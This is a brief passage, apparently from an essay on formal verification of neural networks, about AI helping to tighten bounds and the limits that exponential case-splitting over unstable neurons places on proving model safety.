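Of the remaining obstacles, AI could help most with loose bounds. It could find better ways to bound attention, or do the slow work of explaining a model's parts for compact proofs. The failures so far do not rule this out, although errors without a pattern may have no short explanation.

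Exponential case-splitting is harder to overcome. In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so making verification 1,000 times faster would allow for only about ten more unstable neurons, and a million times faster about twenty. The contest's CORA networks have 1,750 neurons each. Better bounds can avoid many of these cases, but some safe models probably have no short proof of their safety, however capable the system searching for one.
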